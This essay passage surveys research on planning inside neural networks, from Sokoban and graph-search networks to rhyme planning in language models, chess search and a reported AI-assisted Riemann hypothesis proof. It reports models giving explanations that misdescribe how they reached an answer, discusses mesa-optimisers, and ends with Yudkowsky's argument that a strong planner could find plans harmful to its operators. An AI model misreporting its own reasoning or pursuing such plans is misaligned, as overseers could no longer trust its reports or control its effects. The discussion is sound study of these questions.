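They also trained new networks that could choose to wait, with a smaller penalty than for moving. These networks replaced much of the circling with waiting, but the total time spent circling and waiting stayed about the same. Training had therefore taught the original network to delay when its plan was incomplete, although delay earned no reward.

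### How a plan grows on a small board

Probes show that a plan exists but not how the network produces it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the process through the network's weights. The three layers have 96 channels in total, and each channel is a map with one number per square. In each of 20 channels, the numbers represent pushes in one direction. A high number for a square in a "right" channel means that when a box reaches that square, the player will push it right. Another ten channels do the same for the player's own steps, and 29 combine several directions.

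The following invented board is small enough to follow by hand. Walls surround it, and the player starts on a4.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | player | | | |
| **3** | | box | | |
| **2** | | | wall | |
| **1** | | | wall | target |

The solution is to push the box right twice, to d3, and then down twice. Pushing it down twice from b3 loses, because the box would then be on b1, with a wall to its right at c1, and the player could never get beneath it to push it back up. On this board, the mechanism would work roughly as follows.

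1. **Starting.** The network's first weights respond to the box and the target. They raise the numbers for "right" and "down" at b3, where the box stands, and for "down" at d2, from which a box could reach the target.
2. **Extending.** Other weights copy a high number to the next square in the same direction. The two plans at the box grow forwards, one through c3 and the other through b2. The plan at the target grows backwards, from d2 to d3. All this happens in parallel, by about one square each time a layer runs.
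3. **Turning.** A weaker set of weights copies a number from one direction's channel to another's. When the rightward plan reaches d3, it can turn down and join the plan that has grown back from the target. The downward plan reaches b1 and turns right.
4. **Stopping.** Walls produce negative numbers. The wall at c1 therefore prevents the plan from continuing right from b1.
5. **Pruning.** The weights that extend plans also carry negative numbers. The failure at c1 spreads back through b1 and b2 and weakens "down" at b3.
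6. **Choosing.** At each square, the channels for different directions suppress one another. "Right" is now stronger than "down" at b3, so it pushes "down" lower still until only one plan is left.
7. **Acting.** The network copies the box's plan into the player's channels, shifted by a square because the player must stand behind the box. These channels find a way from a4 to a3, and a few others pick out the first step, which is down. Once the player has made a move, the new view of the board erases that part of the plan.

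The researchers tested several of these steps by interfering with them. In a level with two equally good routes, they removed the weights through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, and both plans stayed active. In a larger level where one branch ran into a wall, they made the wall's negative number positive. The network then kept the branch and planned a route through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same change prevented a plan from weakening in 85.1 per cent of the cases they examined in channels for distant moves, but in only 48.9 per cent of cases in channels for imminent moves, where negative numbers also have other uses.

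They also erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing this from the 59 channels that hold plans cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Erasing it from 37 randomly chosen planning channels cut the share by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

The explanation also accounts for the network's failure on larger boards. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network to larger boards and found that it could solve simple zig-zag corridors on boards up to 15 × 15, but no larger, however much extra time it had. The later work showed that the numbers fade as a plan gets longer, because training on small boards had made the weights only as strong as those boards required. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 allowed the network to solve zig-zags up to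 25 × 25, though larger multipliers could make the plan unstable. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the researchers changed the part they thought responsible and the network then solved levels unlike any in its training.

The researchers could not interpret 21 of the channels and do not know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the player by one square or slightly changing an obstacle sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

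### Is this search?

In 2024, the team concluded with low confidence that the network does not search. They had found no record of the values of competing plans, and the levels that needed more waiting were not the ones in which a standard search algorithm examines more positions. Later results, however, show that the network holds competing pieces of a route at the same time, weakens those that run into walls, and selects among the rest by their strength. This is a narrow form of search, and the evidence for it is much more direct than the evidence for search in Leela.

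The network loses points with each step, so it ought to prefer short routes. It normally takes them, but only because they connect to the target sooner. When Taufeeque and colleagues started it with two partly finished plans, one for a route of 13 squares and one for a route of 7, each with two squares left to fill in, it chose the longer route.

The researchers conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that searches for ways to achieve an objective it represents. They treat the strength of a route as the value the network assigns to it. This is reasonable, but the objective is hard to separate from the planning procedure. The weights always extend plans towards target squares, and the network represents little about the consequences of actions beyond how boxes and players move. The experiments give no evidence that it could use the same procedure for a different purpose,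 as a general planner could.

### Following paths through trees and graphs

The DRC has a loop, so its success is weak evidence of what a transformer can do in one pass. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a transformer with six layers and 1.2 million parameters. The input lists the connections of a 16-node tree in random order, followed by a goal and the root. The network has to output the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, it gave the whole path correctly for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees.

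Suppose the root, 1, leads to 4 and 7; 7 leads to 2 and 9; and 9 leads to the goal, 12. To choose between 4 and 7, the network starts at 12 and works backwards. One layer traces 12 back to 9, the next traces 9 back to 7, and the next traces 7 back to 1, so the correct first step is 7. The first layer must combine the two ends of each connection, which leaves five layers for working backwards.

The researchers tested this by replacing an attention head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant height. If the head carries only the identity of that node, the replacement should make no difference. The network kept nearly all its accuracy up to five steps from the goal.

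For longer paths, the network also climbs from several other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at positions in the input that it no longer needs, then joins them to the path from the goal. Disrupting the stored paths had almost no effect when the goal was within five steps, but a large effect when it was farther away. As a crude fallback, the network also raises the score of any child node that has children of its own, since a dead end is usually the wrong choice when the goal is far away. With only six layers, the network thus combines a planning procedure with a heuristic, and the heuristic matters most when the procedure needs more layers than the network has.

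The task is easier than it looks because every node in a tree has only one parent, so the network traces a path backwards from the goal without comparing alternatives. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) uses the same fact in a theoretical analysis of transformers that write out their steps. These transformers can first find the path from the goal to the root and then reverse it.

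This shortcut doesn't work on general graphs, because a node can have several connections leading into it. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* tested small transformers on these graphs and found that their success depended on the choice of training examples. In graphs with randomly placed connections, a network seldom has to look more than one or two steps ahead to choose the right branch. A six-layer network trained on 883 million examples of this kind was unreliable when it had to look further ahead, including five steps, although its training had included such cases.

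The researchers then built a balanced training set in which all distances were equally common and simple shortcuts did not work. The same kind of network became almost perfect, even on the other sets of graphs. It had learned a real procedure, but one with a limited range. When trained only on distances up to 12 steps, it also succeeded at 13 and 14, but not beyond.

On the largest graphs, hardly any of the eight-layer networks mastered even their training examples. Networks that wrote out a search step by step needed fewer layers, but they still had more trouble with larger graphs.

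Success also depends on the shape of the graph. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports that networks judged with near-perfect accuracy whether a path joins two points on a grid, but failed to generalise when the graph consisted of many separate chains. The paper's explanation is that points on a grid can have simple coordinates, while separate chains have no such compact description. If so, the networks may succeed on grids by comparing coordinates rather than following a path.

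### Addition by rotation and by rules of thumb

A network can also find a general procedure that involves no planning. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where numbers start again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

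The network quickly learned its training pairs perfectly but did badly on pairs it had not been trained on. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those other pairs rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking.

By then, the network was no longer looking up answers. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles. If the whole circle represents 113, then 100 is at about 318.6 degrees and 20 at 63.7. Together they make 382.3 degrees, which is the same direction as 22.3 degrees, the angle for 7. For each possible answer c, the network computes a score of the form

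cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

which is largest when c is the correct answer. With k = 1, the neighbouring answer, 8, would score 0.998 against 1 for the correct one, so the two would be hard to tell apart. The network therefore adds up scores for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and its neighbour about −2.

The network's performance fell to chance when the researchers removed these five frequencies from the output, and improved slightly when they removed everything else. They also measured the method's development during training. The network mostly memorised for the first 1,400 passes, then gradually built the rotation method up to pass 9,400. Its accuracy on new pairs jumped only after that, as it discarded the memorised answers.

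This is relevant to the 2021 dispute over whether deeper patterns emerge gradually or suddenly. In this network, the test scores changed suddenly but the mechanism behind them had developed gradually, so a jump in scores is not good evidence of a sudden change in how a network works. The example also supports Yudkowsky's view that training can find one procedure that covers many cases. But the procedure doesn't compare consequences, so a network can move from memorising to a general method without learning to search.

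Networks trained on the same task can learn different methods. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) recounts that transformers trained on modular addition use one of two algorithms, called "Clock" and "Pizza". It also describes work on transformers that do ordinary addition of longer numbers, processing the digits in parallel and using different methods for different positions.

Large language models seem to do arithmetic in a less orderly way. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that they use a "bag of heuristics", in which individual neurons respond to simple properties of a problem and raise the scores of suitable answers. For 38 + 47, for example, one neuron might raise the scores of answers between 80 and 90, and another might raise the scores of answers ending in 5. Only the combination would pick out 85. The paper describes a real neuron that raises the scores of "5", "05" and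 "005", and classifies it as detecting results between 4 and 6. This neuron also raises the scores of unrelated numbers such as 948 and 891, so the model must rely on other neurons to cancel these errors.

Sceptics of look-ahead in Leela have this kind of system in mind, but sums with small numbers suit such a system unusually well, because a few independent facts are enough to identify the answer. Facts about separate squares are not enough in Sokoban, since a single wall can make an otherwise excellent route useless.

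### What made planning appear

A loop helps, but it does not guarantee planning and does not seem to be essential. The LSTM had a loop but solved only 74 per cent of Sokoban levels, probably because its memory was not arranged like the board. Guez and colleagues also tried a DRC with nine separate layers that ran once per move, instead of three layers that ran three times. It learned more slowly at first but eventually solved 94 per cent of the harder levels, against 91.5 per cent for the usual version. That network could still carry information from one move to the next. A ResNet cannot, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that one still forms a plan that influences its moves, and Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet. A network without a loop can therefore form a plan, but its layers limit how far it can extend the plan in one pass, as in the tree-climbing transformer.

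Planning is probably more worthwhile when mistakes are irreversible. When the DRC lacks the extra time it needs to solve a level, it pushes its first box onto a target about four steps too early and often blocks the rest of the solution. A player who could pull boxes back could fix such errors later and would have less reason to plan at the start. This explanation fits the circling behaviour well, but it remains an inference because none of these studies trained the same network on a version of Sokoban with reversible moves.

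There is better evidence that the training examples matter. When trained on 10,000 levels instead of 900,000, the usual DRC had a success rate 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for a smaller DRC with one layer run once per move. With only 1,000 levels, the networks did worse even on the levels they had trained on. Guez and colleagues suggest that a large collection includes enough easy levels to prepare a network for harder ones. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' prediction that varied tasks favour internal search.

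Varied training examples are not enough to teach a network to search reliably. The random graphs in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* included hundreds of millions of different examples, but hardly any required a long search. Networks learned a reliable procedure only when the training set contained many examples on which shortcuts failed. For chess, this suggests that the number of different positions in training matters less than how often a natural-looking move loses to a tactic several moves later.

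The effect of longer training depends on the task. In the DRC, the weights that make directions compete were absent for the first 10 million training steps and had taken their final form by 19 million, less than 1 per cent of the way through training. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same basic planning parts in four other networks trained from different random starting points. The benefit of extra waiting time grew mostly during the first 70 million steps. Much later, it slowly shrank on medium-difficulty levels but not on the hardest ones. The team guesses that the network had learned better rules for when to wait, so forcing it to wait helped less.

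In modular addition, longer training removed memorised answers, but only because the researchers also penalised large weights. The rotation method needs smaller weights than a table of answers, so the penalty gradually favoured it. Without this penalty or something similar, the networks never generalised, however long they trained. More training can therefore replace memorised answers with a procedure, but it can also add heuristics to a procedure that already works. Something like the latter may have happened in Leela, where the last layers often overrule a line that the network has found.

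## Planning in language models, silent and written out

A language model runs one forward pass for each token it writes. It might plan silently, inside those passes, or write a plan out as text and then read it back. Silent planning has to fit into a fixed number of layers, as in Leela. Unlike Leela, a language model keeps the activations from earlier tokens, so a later pass can use a plan that an earlier pass formed. Written planning can continue for as long as the model keeps writing.

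### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known evidence of silent planning comes from rhymed verse. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, starting a plausible line and choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

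The researchers trained a substitute for part of the network, which represents that part's activity as 30 million features, most of which respond to something fairly specific. They then traced how these features influenced one another. They found that features for the words "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the token that ends the first line, before the model had begun the second. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated both.

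When the researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features in the original model, it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The new line also lost the comparison with "like", so the planned word had shaped the words before it too. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. One poem began with the silver moon's gentle light, and the model had originally continued "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "rabbit" injected, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit", which doesn't rhyme but makes sense. In the carrot couplet, a similar intervention had an effect only at the line break.

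This is good evidence that the model looks ahead to a single word. The model also had two candidate words active at once, but nobody has shown that it works out a line for each and compares them, as a search would. The experiment also doesn't show how often the model plans. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model sometimes improvises or because their features didn't capture the plan. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried.

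In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the carrot experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, a newer and more capable model. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt an activation from each version of the description, and steered the model with the difference between the two activations. The steering worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". They changed only one layer, so part of the plan may have been stored elsewhere.

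### Less foresight in open models

Researchers outside the large companies have tested models with public weights, with mixed results. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for silent planning. The model must contain a representation of a future word that causes the model to write that word, and the same representation must cause the model to write earlier words that lead up to it.

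In their simplest test, a model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" only because "accountant" comes after it. They tested five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. The largest wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". The largest model had features for the planned word, and removing them made "an" less likely.

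The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models also had such features, although they often chose the wrong article. When Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the strength of these features by five, the models chose "an" far more often. The mechanism had therefore begun to form in models that could not yet do the task reliably, which fits the gradual deepening that Ngo described.

The same models planned much less in couplets, and began the second line with little preparation. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending directed attention back to the first line, and the model retrieved the sound it had to match. When Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for that sound and strengthened those for another, the larger models produced the new rhyme up to about 40 per cent of the time. Without intervention, they rhyme about 60 per cent of couplets correctly. But the words leading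 up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words had. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word such as "night" became active slightly early and helped to produce a phrase like "in the night".

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *What's the plan?*, which studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They measured the average difference in activations between first lines ending in one sound and first lines ending in another, then added this difference to the activations at the end of a new first line. Without this change, one model followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

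Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words in a line prepare for its rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model supply that last word again. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than expected by chance. They conclude that silent planning is universal, even in models with a billion parameters.

That conclusion seems too strong, because in most of these models steering worked well only on the last word of the first line. Changing the activations there is like changing the word. A model that chooses a rhyme by attending to that word only when the rhyme is due would respond to the change even if it had planned nothing at the line break. The deletion test is better evidence, but a model could pass it by planning only the last few words.

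Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separated these possibilities. In the largest models of three families, their probes could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. They then patched in activations from a poem with a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, patching at the line break produced the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, although the probes had found the rhyme there. Those two models continued to rely on the rhyming word in the first line.

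Five attention heads in Gemma-3-27B copy the information from the rhyming word to the line break and account for about 90 per cent of the effect. Ma and Rui's patches show that these heads carry the sound forward, but not that the model has already chosen a word.

| Model | Intervention at the end of the first line | How often the new rhyme or word appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Injected a planned word | 70% |
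| Claude Opus 4.6 | Edited a description of the activation, in one couplet | About 50% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Replaced the activation at the line break | Up to 63% |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B | Replaced the activation at the line break | Almost never |
| Qwen-3 14B | Weakened one rhyme's features and strengthened another's | About 40% |

The methods differ too much for the percentages to rank the models, but they show that size alone does not determine whether a model plans its rhymes this early. The largest model in the table with a publicly known size has 70 billion parameters and does not plan them this early. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, solves the same kind of rhyming task by improvising. In programming tasks, Gemma-2-2B switches between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next.

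These models also seem to use separate mechanisms to plan for different tasks. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhymes in one model contribute little when it chooses between "a" and "an" before an answer. Hanna and Ameisen likewise think that models learn to plan for common tasks one at a time instead of acquiring a single mechanism. This is somewhat at odds with Yudkowsky's expectation that training would find patterns that work across many subproblems. However, the tasks are so simple that a model may gain little from a shared mechanism.

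### Preparing for later tokens or leaving breadcrumbs

Rhymes are rare in ordinary text. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) asked more generally whether models prepare for later tokens. Researchers already knew that a model's activations contain some information about these tokens, and Wu and colleagues offered two explanations. In pre-caching, the model does extra computation that doesn't help predict the next token, in order to help predict later ones. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes only what it needs for the next token, and this also happens to help with later ones.

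Training can produce pre-caching because later passes read the activations of earlier ones, so an error in predicting the tenth token also adjusts the computation at the third. Wu and colleagues used what they call myopic training, which blocks these adjustments so that each pass is trained only to predict its own next token. If a myopic model does almost as well as an ordinary one, pre-caching can't contribute much to the ordinary model's performance.

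The first experiment used a task in which preparing early helps. The network receives a series of random numbers. Usually it only has to repeat the current number, x, but occasionally it must add up sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers. A network that computes each sine when the number arrives can simply add ten stored results later. Myopic training doesn't reward storing these results, so a myopic network must compute all ten sines at once. When the sum was required one time in ten, the ordinary network's scaled error was 0.016 and the myopic network's was 0.97, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero.

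The difference was much smaller in real text. Wu and colleagues trained models with the design of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, and measured the average negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the right token. The ordinary model scored 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, so the myopic model typically gave the right token about 11 per cent less probability. A version that could not use earlier tokens at all scored 5.33. Most of the benefit of earlier text therefore did not depend on deliberate preparation for later tokens. In another family of models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with size, so Wu and colleagues expect pre-caching to matter more in larger models.

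In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories. The ordinary models scored 2.53 and the myopic ones 3.29, so myopic training cut the typical probability of the right token by more than half. The myopic models learned grammar about as well as the ordinary ones but seemed not to learn more complex properties of the text.

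However, pre-caching is much broader than planning. To continue a phrase that appeared earlier, a network can record at each word which word came before it, then look up that record when the phrase starts again. This is pre-caching because the record doesn't help with the immediate prediction, but the network does not represent any future word. A large gap between ordinary and myopic models could come mostly from storing such records.

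To test the connection in Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues removed features one at a time and compared the effects on the next token and on later ones. They also trained a simple predictor to identify tokens up to five places ahead from the model's activations. Features that mostly affected later tokens were less useful to this predictor than the others. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the model's apparent foresight in ordinary text comes from breadcrumbs.

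The results on verse are consistent with this. Ma and Rui also trained probes on ordinary text, and at a distance of eight tokens these did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The probes did far better in couplets, where the rhyme came on average eight tokens after the line break. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that models trained on artificial grammars prepare mainly for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths store information about much later ones. Language models probably look ahead when they are repeatedly penalised for not doing so, which seldom happens with ordinary prose.

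### Learning to search in writing

In ordinary pretraining, a model also does not have to continue from its own mistakes. If it fails to anticipate "accountant" and predicts "a", it still continues from the "an" in the training text. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may create more pressure to plan, because the model then has to continue from the words it chose. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models scored higher on their planning measures than the versions without that tuning, which is consistent with this suggestion but does not show that reinforcement learning was the cause.

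The effect on written reasoning is easier to follow. Developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as code that must pass tests. In a common method called GRPO, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to train some of their describing models, the model writes a group of attempts, and each receives a score. Training then makes the text of above-average attempts more likely and that of below-average ones less likely.

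Suppose a model writes eight attempts at a problem where the obvious approach fails. In five, it follows that approach to a wrong answer. In the other three, it tests the approach on a small case, finds that it fails and tries something else, and two of these attempts succeed. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure 0.25 below it. The three attempts that test the approach total 0.75 + 0.75 − 0.25 = 1.25, while the five that don't total −1.25. Training therefore encourages the model to test an approach and abandon it if it fails, even though the score depends only on the final answer.

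Over many problems, the model can learn to search in the full sense by writing long passages in which it tries several approaches, works out where each one leads and keeps the one that succeeds. Training can strengthen only what a model already does occasionally, but pretraining text contains many examples of people correcting themselves.

Written reasoning is much easier to read than activations, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the approximate size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5. When they asked the model how it had found the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

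In that case the explanation came after the answer and could not have affected it. Text written before an answer can affect it, because every later pass takes that text as input. But the answer may instead shape the text. Maar and colleagues point to findings that models nudged towards a wrong answer often write reasoning that justifies it. In such cases the model has settled on the answer silently before writing the steps that lead to it. A convincing test of written search would be to change a written step and check whether the conclusion changes.

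### Chess as text

Board games allow a direct comparison between a search that a program controls and one that the model writes out. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), Schultz, Adamek and colleagues trained a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters and the design of Google's Gemini models. They trained it only on text about chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex, so it cannot hold a conversation.

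Without search, the model reads a position, writes a list of legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each, and names the best one. It compares the moves by learned judgement, without writing out the positions they lead to. Almost none of the positions between moves 20 and 50 of its test games had appeared in its training data, so it could not have relied on memorised boards.

For external search, the researchers added a Monte Carlo tree search like AlphaZero's, except that the model also applies the rules of the game. Given a position and a move, it writes the resulting position and the legal replies. On randomly generated boards unlike those in real games, it wrote the resulting position correctly 99.6 per cent of the time.

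| Chess player | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| Model without search | 2923 |
| With 100 simulations per move | 2988 |
| With 250 | 3088 |
| With 500 | 3131 |
| With 1,000 | 3157 |
| With 2,000 | 3209 |
| Stockfish at its strongest setting | 3474 |

The largest search added 286 rating points. The ratings come from matches against Stockfish at different strengths and use a computer rating scale for fast games, although the versions that search are too slow to play at that speed. Ruoss and colleagues' DeepMind network, trained to play without search, rated 2926 in the same tournament but only 2299 against programs on Lichess, so these figures cannot be compared with ratings from other tournaments. Search also helped in the other games, and 100 simulations added 244 points in Connect Four.

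Schultz and colleagues trained the model to write out a search itself, which they call internal search. They built trees of promising moves and replies, used Stockfish to evaluate the positions, and turned each tree into a long text. After further training on these texts, the model could write a tree of a requested size, carry the results back to the starting position and choose a move, with no program directing it. In one position, it initially favoured a move to d6, but after following its three best candidates one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

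The model's strength rose steadily with the size of the search tree it wrote. The researchers ended these games once either side had a decisive advantage, because the training texts did not teach the quickest way to win, so the results are not directly comparable with those for external search. They still show that a transformer can run a useful chess search without an external program. The model learned this procedure by copying finished examples. Reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked can instead reward a model for working out its own procedure.

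### The 2021 predictions and the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians checked it with several programs the next day and confirmed that every step was valid. Claude is in the same broad family as GPT-3, with reinforcement learning and written reasoning added, so the proof is a good test of what Yudkowsky and Ngo expected.

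Yudkowsky's view that an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends clearly still stands. When he said this in 2021, he did not expect an AI to design nanomachinery for protein-built factories to produce before then, and he called the two "different orders of problem". It would therefore be unfair to accuse him of lowering his estimate of how hard mathematics is after losing the argument. His forecast that GPT-4 would not write correct scientific papers also stands, since it concerned a model without the later training.

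The proof is stronger evidence against his suspicion that even very large transformers would not learn deep problem-solving patterns. He had also expected a machine mathematician to need an outer framework like AlphaZero's to direct the search. The proof is only a partial counterexample, because a person did some of the directing. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work, starting in an easier setting and moving to another in which two ideas might combine. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

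The mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October 2026 are a better test. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI newsletter writer, reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. A person who writes one prompt does not steer the search that follows, but a program could still run many attempts and choose among them, so the model may not have directed everything. If the model did decide which approaches to pursue and which to abandon, it learned to do what Yudkowsky had assigned to the framework.

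He was nevertheless right that GPT-3, unlike MuZero, could not use extra computing time to search more deeply. Written reasoning gives language models a way to do this. His "Stack More Layers" prediction held up better when taken literally, as a claim about larger networks with longer training of the same kind, because the successful systems needed something more. It fared worse in a looser sense, because those systems were still transformers, trained and used in a new way.

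Ngo and those who shared his view can therefore point out that the networks scaled, and Yudkowsky can point out that the systems search. Both sides have a fair claim, because their 2021 statements did not say whether a network that learns to search in text counts as the same kind of system or a new kind. Tallinn's version of Amodei's position, that GPT lacked only power, also gains support but leaves out the role of search.

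The proof could also fit Ngo's prediction that mathematics can be done shallowly, perhaps by the kind of mind Yudkowsky imagined, with a wide memory and a very deep search. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". One might expect roughly that from such a mind. But length is weak evidence, because Lean requires far more detail than a mathematician would write down. Claude's late suggestion also sounds more like insight than persistence. To settle the question, someone would have to examine what the model computed when it made the suggestion.

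In another respect, the result fits poorly with Ngo's expectation that systems with little generality would keep solving the great challenges, as they had in chess and Go. Alpöge worked with Claude, a general-purpose model that also writes programs and verse. This looks like the bundling of skills in Yudkowsky's analogy of the red and blue cars. But Yudkowsky's argument was about abilities that appear without training, and Claude's breadth may reflect its training on text about nearly everything.

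The achievement is also weak evidence about whether deep reasoning arrived suddenly. In a comment on Ngo's 2021 write-up, the researcher Carl Shulman suggested that a lower error rate per step could disproportionately improve long chains of reasoning. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it completes 100 steps without an error about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, it does so about 90 per cent of the time. A small, gradual improvement inside the network can therefore look like a sudden increase in what the model can prove, especially if it has also learned to check its work.

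Long plans are also unusually easy to keep coherent in mathematics. A proof of 17 million lines would fail if even one necessary step were invalid, so it has a coherence that Soares did not expect from systems like GPT-3. But that coherence comes partly from the proof checker, Lean, which can reject an invalid step as soon as it appears. A model that plans a business or a military campaign has no such program to check which steps will work.

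## Whether a planning part turns a tool into an agent

A tool answers questions or gives advice within a set job, while an agent pursues outcomes in the world over time. People who worry about planning inside tools usually argue that a system that plans must have a goal, that planning learned for one job will carry over to others, and that a system that can plan about anything will sooner or later pursue outcomes in the world. Any of these claims could be false even if the others are true.

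In his January 2022 review of the exchange between Ngo and Yudkowsky, the blogger Scott Alexander placed chess engines partway between tool and agent. He expected them to have parts that plan a few moves ahead, with subgoals such as capturing the queen. He did not call them agents, because they do not try to learn new facts about the world, but he thought the same kind of training could produce an agent if applied to something smarter. He acknowledged that tools had a good record. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote about minds and machines, had speculated that a program able to beat the best human players would be clever enough to give up chess and study philosophy.

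### Dangerous plans without a dangerous mind

Ngo asked Yudkowsky to suppose a system made much better plans than any human but only wrote them down for people to read. Yudkowsky asked how the system would select the plans. He argued that if it designed molecular machines, having a person retype its DNA sequences into an email would not obviously be safer than letting it send them straight to a laboratory. Ngo then asked why a planner could not produce plans the way the visual cortex recognises objects, without aiming at a result. Yudkowsky replied that this was like asking for "nonwet water". He argued that a plan is a path through time to an outcome, so anything that reliably produces good plans is selecting for outcomes, however it works.

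His paperclip time machine was meant to illustrate this. The idea came from a story he had written about a time loop that had to stay self-consistent. The loop killed the people who built the machine because they would otherwise have prevented the events it depended on, although nothing in the story wanted them dead. Likewise, if killing a machine's programmers would lead to more paperclips, that is a fact about the world, and a strong enough search for paperclips will find it.

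This argument shows that a plan can be dangerous even if its source has no feelings or wishes. But the time machine selects outputs by their actual effects on the whole world, and no training process does that. If it selected chess moves that led the opponent to resign, it might choose a bad move that happened to make a nervous opponent panic. AlphaZero's training could not have rewarded a move for causing panic, because its opponent was a copy of itself in a simulated game. How a system works therefore matters in at least one respect, because it determines which effects can influence the choice.

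Ngo next proposed a planner for hypothetical problems, which takes a description of a situation and a goal and returns a plan that would work there. He thought this differed from a system trying to achieve something in its own circumstances. Yudkowsky agreed that such a planner was a coherent idea and would be noticeably less dangerous, but he doubted that gradient descent would produce one. He also warned that a plan that would kill the planner's operators in a hypothetical situation might harm its real operators too. His main concern was that someone could describe the real world to the planner as a hypothetical. It would then produce the same dangerous plans as an agent, without having acquired any new desire. Soares observed that writing a plan is still different from carrying it out, and Yudkowsky accepted this but considered the difference no bigger than a single line of code.

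Leela's network is a hypothetical planner in a small way, since it handles an invented puzzle just as it handles a live game. Switching it from puzzles to live games is as easy as Yudkowsky said, but the switch only produces real chess moves. The same switch is dangerous for a planner whose hypothetical problems already include people, laboratories and computers.

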